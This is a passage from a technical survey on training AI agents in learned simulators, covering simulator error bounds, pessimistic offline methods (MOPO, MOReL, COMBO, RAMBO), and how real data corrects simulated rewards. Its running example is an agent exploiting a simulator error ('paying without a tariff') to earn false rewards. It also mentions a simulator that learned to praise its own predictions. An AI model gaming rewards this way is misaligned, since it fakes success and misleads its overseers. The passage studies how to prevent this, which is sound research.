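Longer horizons require much better simulators. A safe horizon of 100 steps would need a δ of about 0.0001. But a short horizon makes the agent discount later rewards heavily. With γ at 0.82, a reward ten steps away counts for only about 14% of its value.

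That drawback can be worth accepting when the simulator is poor. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, generated 1,000 small random environments and built models of them from between 5 and 50 short sessions of random actions. They scored every policy in the real environment with γ at 0.99, but policies planned with a lower γ could score higher. The best γ for planning tended to rise as the models got more data. They explain that a lower γ leaves fewer policies that could be the best under some model, and so fewer ways to fit the model's errors.

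### Does this apply to web agents?

The theorems assume a finite number of situations and an agent that sees each one in full, but a web agent sees only part of its situation. For example, two railway pages that look identical can respond differently to the same click because one train is sold out. The proofs don't cover such cases.

δ is a bigger problem, because measuring it would require the real probability of every possible response to every action in every situation. Jiang notes that even the average of this kind of error is hard to estimate directly. δ can also be as large for a harmless difference as for a serious one. If a real page always displays "12 seats" and the simulator always writes "twelve seats", δ is 1, its highest possible value, and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is two steps. The shortcut of paying without a tariff gives the same δ, and so the same safe horizon, because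 the simulator always accepts the payment and the real site never does.

A simulator's average accuracy can't replace δ. Lee and colleagues describe a deliberately simple model that must predict whether a program succeeds and ten details unrelated to success. For each program, the model can use only one probability for all eleven predictions. Program A succeeds 80% of the time, and each of its other details is positive 10% of the time. For program B, the figures are 30% and 90%. The probabilities that fit the data best are 16% for A and 85% for B, so the model always picks the worse program. Most of the text on a web page is similarly irrelevant to whether a purchase succeeds.

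*GroundedDream* (2026) directly compares rankings of several versions of a robot-control policy. Two learned simulators overestimated how often the policies succeeded, especially the weaker policies. This made the policies look more alike than they were, so a small error can more easily reverse their ranking.

Even where reversals exist, they can be much smaller than the theorem allows. Bhamidipaty and colleagues calculated the largest reversal in some three-state environments with γ = 0.9. In one, δ was 0.81 and the theorem allowed a reversal of up to 8.79, but the largest was 0.66. In another, δ was lower, at 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35.

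The safe horizons in the table look similar to the lengths that have worked in practice, which is suggestive but not proof. DynaWeb's agents did best with four or five imagined steps, and its simulator got roughly 6% of pages wrong. With δ = 0.06 and ε = 1, the formula gives 5.1 steps. But the 6% is an average rather than the maximum that δ stands for. DynaWeb's reward is also never more than 1 for a whole session, so a tolerance of ε = 1 would allow any reversal. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 1.9 steps.

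Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose training simulators to avoid only the errors that change an agent's score. They treat training as a game in which one player looks for the policy whose real and simulated scores differ most, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference:

minimize over simulators [ maximum over policies | real score − simulated score | ]

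If the largest difference falls to ε, no reversal bigger than ε can remain. A simulator could meet this standard if it wrote "twelve seats" instead of "12 seats", but not if it accepted payment without a tariff. In simple movement tasks, this method reduced errors in the situations that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the simulator came close to the best possible real performance. Nobody seems to have tried it on a simulated website. Finding the policy with the largest difference there would require testing on the real site.

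## Does it help to distrust the simulator where it is unsure?

It helps in simulated robot tasks, sometimes a great deal. In a method called *pessimism*, training lowers the score of imagined steps where the simulator is unsure, so agents learn to avoid its errors. Hardly anyone has tried this with simulators of websites and software, partly because it is hard to tell when a language model is unsure what a page will show.

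The two standard forms of pessimism date from 2020. Both are for *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, so no new data from the real environment corrects the simulator during training.

### A penalty for uncertain steps

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward for each imagined step:

penalized reward = r − λu(s, a)

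Here r is the ordinary reward, u(s, a) estimates how wrong the simulator may be about action a in state s, and λ sets the weight given to u.

Suppose an agent practising on a simulated railway site has four possible plans. The recordings contain many examples of the first, few of the second and none of the third. The table adds up u over the steps of each plan and shows the plan's score for four values of λ:

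| Plan | Real success | Simulated success | Total u | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a tariff, then pay | 80% | 80% | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.775 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| Use the "Buy again" button | 95% | 95% | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.65 | −5.05 |
| Pay without a tariff | 0% | 100% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −11.00 |
| Leave the site | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

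With no penalty, the agent learns to pay without a tariff. Once λ exceeds about 0.36, the familiar plan scores higher than this shortcut. At 0.5, the agent learns to use "Buy again", which is unfamiliar but works. At 1, it keeps to the familiar plan, even though "Buy again" is better. At 20, every attempt to buy a ticket scores below zero, so the agent learns to leave the site.

Yu and colleagues proved that the penalized score never exceeds the real score if u is at least as large as the simulator's true error for every state and action, and λ is large enough to cover the reward that a wrong prediction can affect. If the only reward is 0 or 1 at the end, a λ of 1 is enough. The trained agent's real score can then fall below any other policy's by at most 2λ times that other policy's total u. In the example, this would guarantee a success rate of at least 0.80 − 2 × 0.05, or 70%.

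But the example breaks the condition. The simulator is completely wrong about paying without a tariff, so u should be 1 for that plan, but it is only 0.60. With λ at 1, the shortcut scores 0.40, which is above its real value of 0. The penalty still puts the shortcut below the familiar plan, but if u were only 0.10, the shortcut would score 0.90 and rank above it.

In practice, Yu and colleagues train several neural networks separately on the same recordings. Each predicts a range of possible next states, and u is the width of the widest range. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees this estimate is large enough, so they choose λ by hand.

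A wide range can also reflect real randomness, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes from uncertainty due to a lack of data. If a payment service fails one time in five, a simulator with plenty of recordings can predict that rate accurately, and the agent has no reason to avoid the step. Disagreement between separately trained networks is a better sign of missing data, but when Yu and colleagues used it as the penalty, it worked no better than the width of the ranges.

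The penalty helped most when the agent had to do something new. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated two-legged robot running, and the agent had to make it jump as high as possible. It scored 4,017 on average with the penalty and −981 without it, although the scores without it varied enormously between runs. In another, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees instead of straight ahead, and the agent scored 2,531 with the penalty and 19 without it. On recordings of the two-legged robot's ordinary running task, the penalty made almost no difference (6,406 with it and 6,409 without). The penalty also couldn't make up for missing data. Even with it, the four-legged robot failed to learn to run at 60 or 90 degrees.

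### Ending the rollout

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. It trains four models and compares their predictions for each imagined step. If any two differ by more than a set threshold, the rollout moves to a state called HALT, where the agent gets a bad reward from then on. If two models predicted a confirmation page after an early payment on the railway site and the other two predicted an error, the attempt would end as a failure.

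A cut-off is simple, but it rules out plans that pass briefly through unfamiliar situations. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar situations. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a newer method that also ends uncertain rollouts, but gives zero reward from that point rather than a large negative reward.

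The guarantee for MOReL resembles the one for MOPO. If the simulator is accurate on every step it is allowed to predict, a policy's simulated score can exceed its real score by only a small amount. But disagreement between models is again only a proxy for the true error.

Kidambi and colleagues trained agents with and without HALT on four simulated robots. Without HALT, the agents at first learned about as well as those trained with some earlier methods, but on three of the robots their real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. With HALT, real performance rose steadily, and the simulated score never went far above it. MOReL had the best average score in 12 of the 20 combinations of robot and recordings.

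MOReL's success depended on what the recordings contained. On the four-legged robot, it scored 3,663 with recordings from a partly trained agent and 1,001 with the same number of steps from random movements. Kidambi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no offline method can avoid a loss when the best policy needs steps that the recordings lack.

### Pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

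*COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared MOPO's uncertainty estimate with the simulator's true error on the jumping and angled-running tasks, and found that the estimate predicted the error poorly. MOPO's penalty had still helped greatly on both tasks, so even a rough estimate can be useful.

COMBO doesn't need an estimate of the simulator's uncertainty. It trains a critic on both recorded and imagined steps, lowering the values of imagined steps and raising those of recorded ones, so an imagined plan has to look considerably better than the recorded behaviour before the agent prefers it. COMBO scored 5,309 on the jumping task, compared with MOPO's 4,017. In another test, the recordings came from agents that had learned to open a door with a robot arm, and the new agent had to close it. COMBO succeeded 98.3% of the time, MOPO 65.8% and MOReL 42.9%.

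Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, make the simulator itself pessimistic. They alternate between training the agent to score well and training the simulator to minimize

w × (agent's value in the simulator) − log P(recorded next state and reward)

The first term pushes the simulator towards outcomes that are bad for the agent, and the second keeps it faithful to the recordings. The weight w is very small (0.0003 or 0), so the simulator follows the recordings where they exist and the first term elsewhere. A railway simulator trained this way would still predict ordinary purchases correctly, but it would tend to reject a payment without a tariff, since no recording shows one succeeding. It might wrongly reject the "Buy again" button for the same reason.

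Rigter and colleagues compared the methods on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for offline learning. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. These are the averages:

| Method | 12 robot movement tests | 6 maze tests |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 34 | 0 |
| MOReL | 64 | 0 |
| COMBO | 64 | 23 |
| RAMBO | 69 | 11 |
| RAMBO without pessimism | 58 | 8 |
| CQL, which uses no simulator | 64 | 51 |

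RAMBO's pessimism added 11 points on the movement tests. Some of RAMBO's lead over the other methods came from choosing each test's settings by trying the agents in the real environment. When Rigter and colleagues chose the settings from the training data alone, the average score fell to 65. For some sets of recordings, the best setting had no pessimism.

CQL is also pessimistic, but it learns directly from the recordings, without a simulator. It matched MOReL and COMBO on movement tasks and did far better in the mazes. Rigter and colleagues suspect that agents trained in simulators move too aggressively in the mazes and hit the walls. Pessimism therefore makes a simulator safer to use, but an agent may still do as well or better by learning directly from the recordings.

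### Training against an agent that looks for errors

Dann and colleagues also propose a game between the simulator and an opponent. In their game, the simulator changes to close the largest gap between any policy's real and simulated scores, whereas in RAMBO it changes to make the agent's plans fail.

Searching every policy for the largest gap is impractical, so they use an easier substitute:

1. A critic learns to tell real next states from simulated ones, which shows where the simulator's predictions are wrong.
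2. A second agent acts in the real environment and gets a reward for reaching those places.
3. The simulator trains on what happened there, and the process repeats.

They proved that

largest gap ≤ γ × L × (most prediction error that any policy can collect)

The last quantity is the best possible score for the error-seeking agent. L measures how much a small difference between two states can change the expected reward. For a robot, L may be modest, because moving a leg by a millimetre usually changes little. On a railway website, changing "1 seat left" to "0 seats left" can turn success into failure, so L could be large and the guarantee very weak.

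A second proof covers many rounds of the game. If the simulator learns well enough from each round, the average gap falls to a level set by how closely the best available simulator can fit reality. The opponent can't force the simulator to keep making errors it could have learned to avoid.

In their simplest experiment, an agent crossed a room through a narrow gap where a strong wind blew. A simulator trained on random movements had few examples from the gap and predicted the wind badly. The critic identified this area, the next rounds collected data there, and the final simulator reproduced the wind correctly.

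They then compared the method with ordinary training on five simulated movement tasks. For a pendulum, the error in the most sensitive situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, which is the intended trade. Ordinary training had only the initial recordings, which contained few sensitive situations, while the new method could collect more data. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra data alone.

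The test of trained agents was fairer because both methods used a million real steps to build their simulators. Agents trained only in the new method's simulators did well on all four real tasks, while agents trained in the ordinary simulators failed on three.

The drawback for web agents is that, in the second step, the error-seeking agent would deliberately try odd purchases and unusual sequences of clicks on a real site.

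### When is a language model unsure?

Researchers can measure how far apart two predictions from a robot simulator are, because each is a list of numbers. A language simulator writes a page instead, and researchers can estimate its uncertainty in at least four ways.

The first measure of uncertainty uses the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. It works well when there are only a few possible outcomes. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts how a machine-learning program will end. Its uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the most likely outcome, so if a clean run has a probability of 70%, the uncertainty is 0.30. The same calculation is not very informative for a whole page. A page of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, has an overall probability of only 5%, so its uncertainty would be 0.95 even if every alternative page meant the same thing.

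Researchers can also have the simulator predict the same step several times. If six of ten samples show a confirmation page and four show an error, the simulator is unsure. But "Payment received" and "Your ticket is booked" describe the same result in different words, so researchers have to compare the samples by meaning. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* uses such a comparison to train a model's predictions. Comparing by meaning can wrongly treat two pages as equivalent when one lacks the item the agent needs, as Huang and colleagues found.

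Repeated samples also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Comparing different models may help, but it requires running all of them, and they can still share an error. For example, if none of their recordings shows anyone paying without a tariff, they may all predict a confirmation. Imgrund and colleagues saw two terminal simulators make the same mistake about a new command option.

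The method that takes the least computation is to prompt the simulator to state its confidence in each prediction. The stated confidence is useful only if it matches the simulator's accuracy, so that about 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence are right. Training could easily break this match, because a simulator could learn to overstate its confidence, just as the Qwen Team's simulator learned to output praise for its own predictions.

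Even a good uncertainty estimate may only weaken the incentive to take a shortcut. In the earlier GRPO example, two of the four attempts were successes, one real and one false, and each got an advantage of +1. If u is 0.60 for the false success and 0.05 for the others, a penalty with λ = 1 raises the real success's advantage to +1.55 and lowers the false one's to +0.21. Training still reinforces the shortcut, though much less. If u were 1 for the false success, its advantage would be negative.

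An agent can also use the simulator's uncertainty to decide what to find out. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a simulator that the agent can query about hidden parts of the current situation, such as whether a car is in the driver's blind spot. If the answer is uncertain, the agent checks before it acts. On the railway site, it could reopen the basket to confirm the tariff before it pays, whereas a penalty for uncertainty would only have taught it to avoid the situation.

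### Trials with language and video simulators

Few trials have used these ideas with language agents, and nobody seems to have trained a web agent with a penalty like MOPO's or a cut-off like MOReL's and then tested it on real websites. The nearest example is *DreamPhase* (Hamidi, Ye and Plataniotis), in which a language agent plans with imagined futures. The system scores each future by its value minus its uncertainty, and a safety check can reject it. The agent's own model stays fixed, so *DreamPhase* tests planning rather than training.

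Mao and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated shop and kept all the simulated rewards they had not checked, on the grounds that most were correct. A pessimistic version would have discarded or reduced the doubtful ones.

There is more work with simulators that predict images or robot movements. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) save compute by measuring disagreement between small added predictors instead of between several full simulators. They exclude unreliable imagined rollouts from training and reward the agent for exploring places where the predictors disagree. They report better results than earlier methods on Atari games, simulated driving, robot control and mazes. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO to train policies for physical robots.

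*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) trains a simulator to give each imagined step a trust score. In one example from the survival game Crafter, lava appeared in the real game at the second step but never in the simulation. By the sixth step, trust had fallen to 0.16, compared with 0.42 in rollouts that began in calm scenes. Over ten runs on simulated robots, dropping the least trusted fifth of imagined steps removed 11.0% of the prediction error, more than with any other signal tested.

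Another option is to measure the simulator's error instead of estimating it. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) does this for robots by replaying recorded actions in the simulator and comparing the results with what really happened. The larger the mismatch, the shorter the imagined rollouts and the smaller the share of imagined data in training. Both changes are needed because shortening rollouts prevents long, inaccurate ones but doesn't limit how many bad short ones enter training. The check needs no new real-world steps, but it can measure errors only for recorded actions.

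## How much real experience is still needed?

The amount depends on what the real experience is for. DynaWeb's web agent improved substantially once about 40% of its training sessions were real recordings. An agent that proposes improvements to language models learned from about 120 simulated results for every real one. Researchers bring in real data at six points:

| Use of real data | Example |
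|---|---|
| Training the simulator | DreamGym's simulator learned from 3,600 recorded WebShop sessions |
| Starting imagined sessions | DynaWeb's agent starts from recorded pages |
| Giving the simulator examples as it predicts | DreamGym looks up similar past steps |
| Training the agent on real sessions too | Half of DynaWeb's training sessions are recordings |
| Correcting simulated rewards | WMRL, a method for training research agents, runs about 10% of task groups for real |
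| Finishing with real practice | DreamGym's agents take 5,000 real steps |

### What "zero real data" leaves out

Chen and colleagues count DreamGym's real data as 0 only because they leave out the recordings that trained its simulator. People recorded 1,600 of the 3,600 WebShop sessions, and the rest came from an expert agent and random exploration.

Other results that seem to need no real experience also depend on simulators trained on real data. Li and colleagues found that agents trained to imitate 1,000 simulated sessions did about as well as agents trained on 1,000 real ones. But according to their survey of text simulators, the simulator, Word2World, had learned from 40,000 to 70,000 real sessions in each environment. That is at least 40 real sessions for each simulated one, so the simulator saves real data only if it produces many more sessions. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the practice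 tasks for the OpenClaw assistant were based on real sessions, and the simulator had trained on real recordings of other software.

Wang and colleagues came closest to training without any recordings. They used an untrained GPT-5 as the simulator, and their agents' scores barely changed.

The number of recorded sessions a simulator needs depends on how open-ended its environment is. The survey reports that Word2World stopped improving after about 20,000 sessions in the household game ALFWorld and in simulated science experiments. It was still improving at 70,000 sessions in WebShop and at 160,000 with StableToolBench's software tools.

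A simulator can be useful well before it stops improving. Chen and colleagues trained a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of DreamGym's simulator on 20,000 WebShop steps, and agents that practised in it succeeded about 55% of the time. On WebArena, a simulator already trained on other websites gave better results when recordings were scarce, but the advantage disappeared as recordings increased.

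### Real examples during prediction

DreamGym's simulator looks up similar past steps. Without them, the agent's success rate fell from 63.9% to 59.2% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 9.7% on WebArena-Lite, where the drop is about six tasks out of 165. Both drops are smaller than those from removing the simulator's reasoning.

This test does not isolate the value of real examples, because the store starts with real recordings but DreamGym keeps adding simulated steps to it. If the simulator once accepted a payment without a tariff, it could later retrieve that step and repeat the mistake. Comparing the mixed store with one containing only real steps would show whether this happens.

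Real text can help even if it doesn't record an agent's actions. The survey describes R-WoM, which finds relevant software tutorials and gives them to the simulator. The simulator's predictions remained useful for up to three steps on a test of desktop tasks, then got worse.

### Real sessions in the training mix

Ding and colleagues trained DynaWeb agents on different mixes of real and imagined sessions. Agents trained only on imagined sessions tended to do worse than an agent that had only imitated recordings. Agents trained with about 40% real sessions did much better than the imitation-only agent, and larger shares of real sessions added little.

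Ding and colleagues conclude that the real sessions corrected the simulator's systematic errors. The sessions may also have helped by giving the agent successes to imitate, which would help even in a perfect simulator. If an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts, 43% of groups of eight attempts will contain no successes, and the agent will learn nothing from them. Replacing three of the eight attempts with recorded successes guarantees that every group contains some. To separate the two effects, researchers could mix the same recordings with attempts on WebArena itself.

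The 40% figure probably doesn't apply everywhere. DreamGym's agents trained only on simulated sessions and still beat agents trained by imitation on WebShop and WebArena-Lite. DynaWeb's real sessions were existing recordings, so using them required no new contact with a website.

Fresh real sessions cost more, particularly with physical robots. *ReCal-VLA* (2026) mixed real and simulated attempts to train a robot to fold cloth. The robot came within 2 points of one trained only on real attempts, while using 72% fewer real attempts.

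### Finishing in the real environment

Chen and colleagues also let DreamGym's agents practise in the real environment after the simulator. The table gives success rates for an 8-billion-parameter agent trained with GRPO:

| Test | Simulator only | Simulator, then 5,000 real steps | 80,000 real steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.9% | 75.0% | 65.0% |
| ALFWorld | 66.3% | 75.9% | 70.9% |
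| WebArena-Lite | 9.1% | 9.7% | 6.1% |

On WebShop, the agent trained with the simulator scored 10 points higher than the one trained only in the real shop, and it took a sixteenth as many real steps. Adding the roughly 36,000 recorded steps used to train the simulator brings its total to about 41,000, roughly half as many as the other agent took.

Across agents and training algorithms, the final phase improved all six results on WebShop, by an average of 7.7 points, and all six on ALFWorld, by an average of 7.0 points. On WebArena-Lite, the average gain was only 0.4 points. Two agents got worse, including one that fell from 12.7% to 11.2%, and a third stayed the same.

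The final phase on WebArena was probably too small. At about ten steps per session, 5,000 steps allowed only about 500 sessions. With eight attempts per task, the agent could practise only about 62 of the 647 training tasks. It also failed most of the time, so many sets of eight attempts would have contained no success to learn from. The same number of steps is more useful on WebShop, where the agent already succeeded in most attempts. WebArena's unreliable scoring may also have hindered learning.

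This combination outperformed training from scratch in the real WebShop and ALFWorld in nine of the 12 comparisons and was slightly behind in the other three, although Chen and colleagues write that it "consistently outperforms" such training. They also report an improvement of over 40% in their introduction, but only the WebArena results support that figure. The largest relative gain on the other two tests was 15%.

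### Rescaling predicted scores

A small amount of real experience can also correct the simulator's rewards throughout training. Yang and colleagues do this in WMRL (World Model RL), which trains research agents on machine-learning competitions and replaces most real runs with predicted scores. The simulator is the same model the agent started from and is not trained further.

At each training step, WMRL also runs the programs in about 10% of the task groups. It compares their real scores with the predicted ones and fits a curve that converts one into the other. The curve can never fall as the predicted score rises. For example, suppose four programs have these scores:

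| Predicted score | Real score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The simulator ranked the middle two programs in the wrong order, so the curve assigns both of them the average of their two scores. The curve then converts the predicted scores of all the programs that WMRL did not run.

WMRL also gives the real groups more weight in training:

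weight of a real group = 1 + current error / error after warm-up

The error is the average squared difference between corrected and real scores. Each simulated group has a weight of 1. If one group in ten is real and the error has not changed since the warm-up, the real group has a weight of 2 and accounts for 2/11 (18%) of the total weight. If the error triples, the real group's share rises to 31%.

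The table gives the results for the larger of two agents, which has 9 billion parameters. The scores are average percentiles on the leaderboards of competitions that the agent had not trained on:

| Training | MLE-Dojo | DSBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 23.9 | – |
| Real scores only | 18.8 | 31.2 | 1,174 |
| Simulated scores only | 16.1 | 28.0 | 330 |
| Both, without correction | 16.8 | 29.5 | – |
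| Both, with extra weight for real groups | 18.0 | 31.2 | – |
| Both, with rescaled predictions | 19.4 | 31.7 | – |
| WMRL, with both corrections | 21.6 | 32.8 | 349 |

Adding 10% real groups helped only a little. The same real runs helped far more when WMRL also used them to correct the other 90%, and they added only 19 GPU-hours to training on simulated scores. WMRL even beat training on real scores alone. The theory does not explain this, since it predicts only that WMRL will approach the result of training on real scores.

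The method has two weaknesses. First, the curve can't separate a good program from a bad one if both have the same predicted score. If a simulator of the railway site gives a score of 1 to both a proper purchase and the shortcut without a tariff, their scores would still be equal after the correction. Second, the weighting responds only to changes in the error. Under Yang and colleagues' formula, a simulator that is equally bad throughout leaves the weight of a real group at 2, even though they expect WMRL to rely mainly on real runs when outcomes are unpredictable.

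### Testing the most promising proposals

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses real runs to change what its simulator predicts. Its method, LM2LM, trains an agent to propose changes to how a language model is built and trained. One real test of a proposal can take 45 GPU-hours, so testing 25,600 proposals at that rate would cost over $16 million.

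GPT-6 Sol acts as the simulator. It predicts how much each new proposal would help, based on the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt. At three points in training, the researchers test some of the agent's highest-rated proposals and add the results to the prompt. These tests require another 100 real experiments in total, while the simulator rates more than 24,000 proposals.

The proposals that the simulator rates highest are good ones to test in reality, because training will make them more common. In one case, the simulator predicted a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 from a change to NanoChat, a small language model, but the real result was a loss of 1.46. When the simulator kept only its original records, the share of NanoChat proposals that included this change rose from 30% to 79%. The share fell to 8% when the records included the real result.

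Lin and colleagues also tested how accurately the simulator predicted which of two proposals would work better. With fixed records, its accuracy fell from 72% early in training to 37% at the end, which is worse than guessing. With updated records, it was still 61% at the end.

They compared three ways of choosing the second 100 experiments. The gains are reductions in the language model's prediction error, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text:

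| Second 100 experiments | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Random experiments, added before training | 14.8 |
| Random proposals from the agent during training | 10.8 |
| The agent's highest-rated proposals during training | 17.1 |

Random proposals from the current agent were less useful than experiments chosen in advance, so fresh results alone were not enough. But the averages depend heavily on the Qwen3 family of models. In the full method, about four fifths of the total gain came from 12 of the 60 test cases, all with Qwen3 models. On NanoChat, the trained agent's proposals still made the model slightly worse on average.

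This approach could correct the ticket shortcut, because the simulator could learn from a record of the rejected payment to stop accepting it. Finding the shortcut would be harder because most simulated websites give a reward of 0 or 1, so every apparent success ties for the highest rating. If 1% of attempts use the shortcut and 80% appear to succeed, only about one in 80 of the top-rated attempts would reveal the problem.

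### When the recordings no longer fit the agent

An agent needs fresh real data when training takes it into situations the recordings do not cover. *Rollback* (2026), on training robots, treats this as a general requirement, because an improving policy moves towards the situations the simulator's data covers least. When LM2LM used fixed records, the gap between predicted and real rewards rose sharply only after two thirds of the main training run, so a simulator that works well at the start may still need new data later.

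Several projects therefore update the simulator as the agent learns. Fang and colleagues retrain WebEvolver's simulator on real sessions from each new version of the agent. *WoVR* (2026) trains a robot in a simulator, collects a limited number of real attempts by the improved robot, and uses them to refine the simulator.

*CoMAP* (2026) trains its simulator on actions that a language agent has really taken. The simulator predicts the result of each action, while a "teacher" version of the same model also receives the actual result. Training then moves the simulator's word probabilities towards the teacher's. The position paper *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) similarly recommends that agents act in the real world mainly to collect data and run tests, and that the data be used to improve both the simulator and the agent.

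Chen and colleagues are more optimistic about small sets of recordings. They prove that practice in a simulator improves an agent's real performance if the simulated gain is larger than the combined penalties for how much the policy changes and for the simulator's errors. They suggest that a little data can make these errors very small. But the proof uses the largest error in any situation, including those that no recording covers. With rewards of up to 1 per step and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the highest possible score is 10, and a largest error of 1% in predicting the next state subtracts 3.6 points from the guaranteed improvement.

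Recordings of a live site also go out of date when the site changes, even if the agent stays the same. If a railway adds a step to its payment form, agents will keep learning the old procedure from a simulator trained on last year's sessions. Collecting new sessions by testing an agent's most promising purchases on the live site means buying the tickets, which simulators were meant to avoid. Researchers would need a test account or a working copy of the site.
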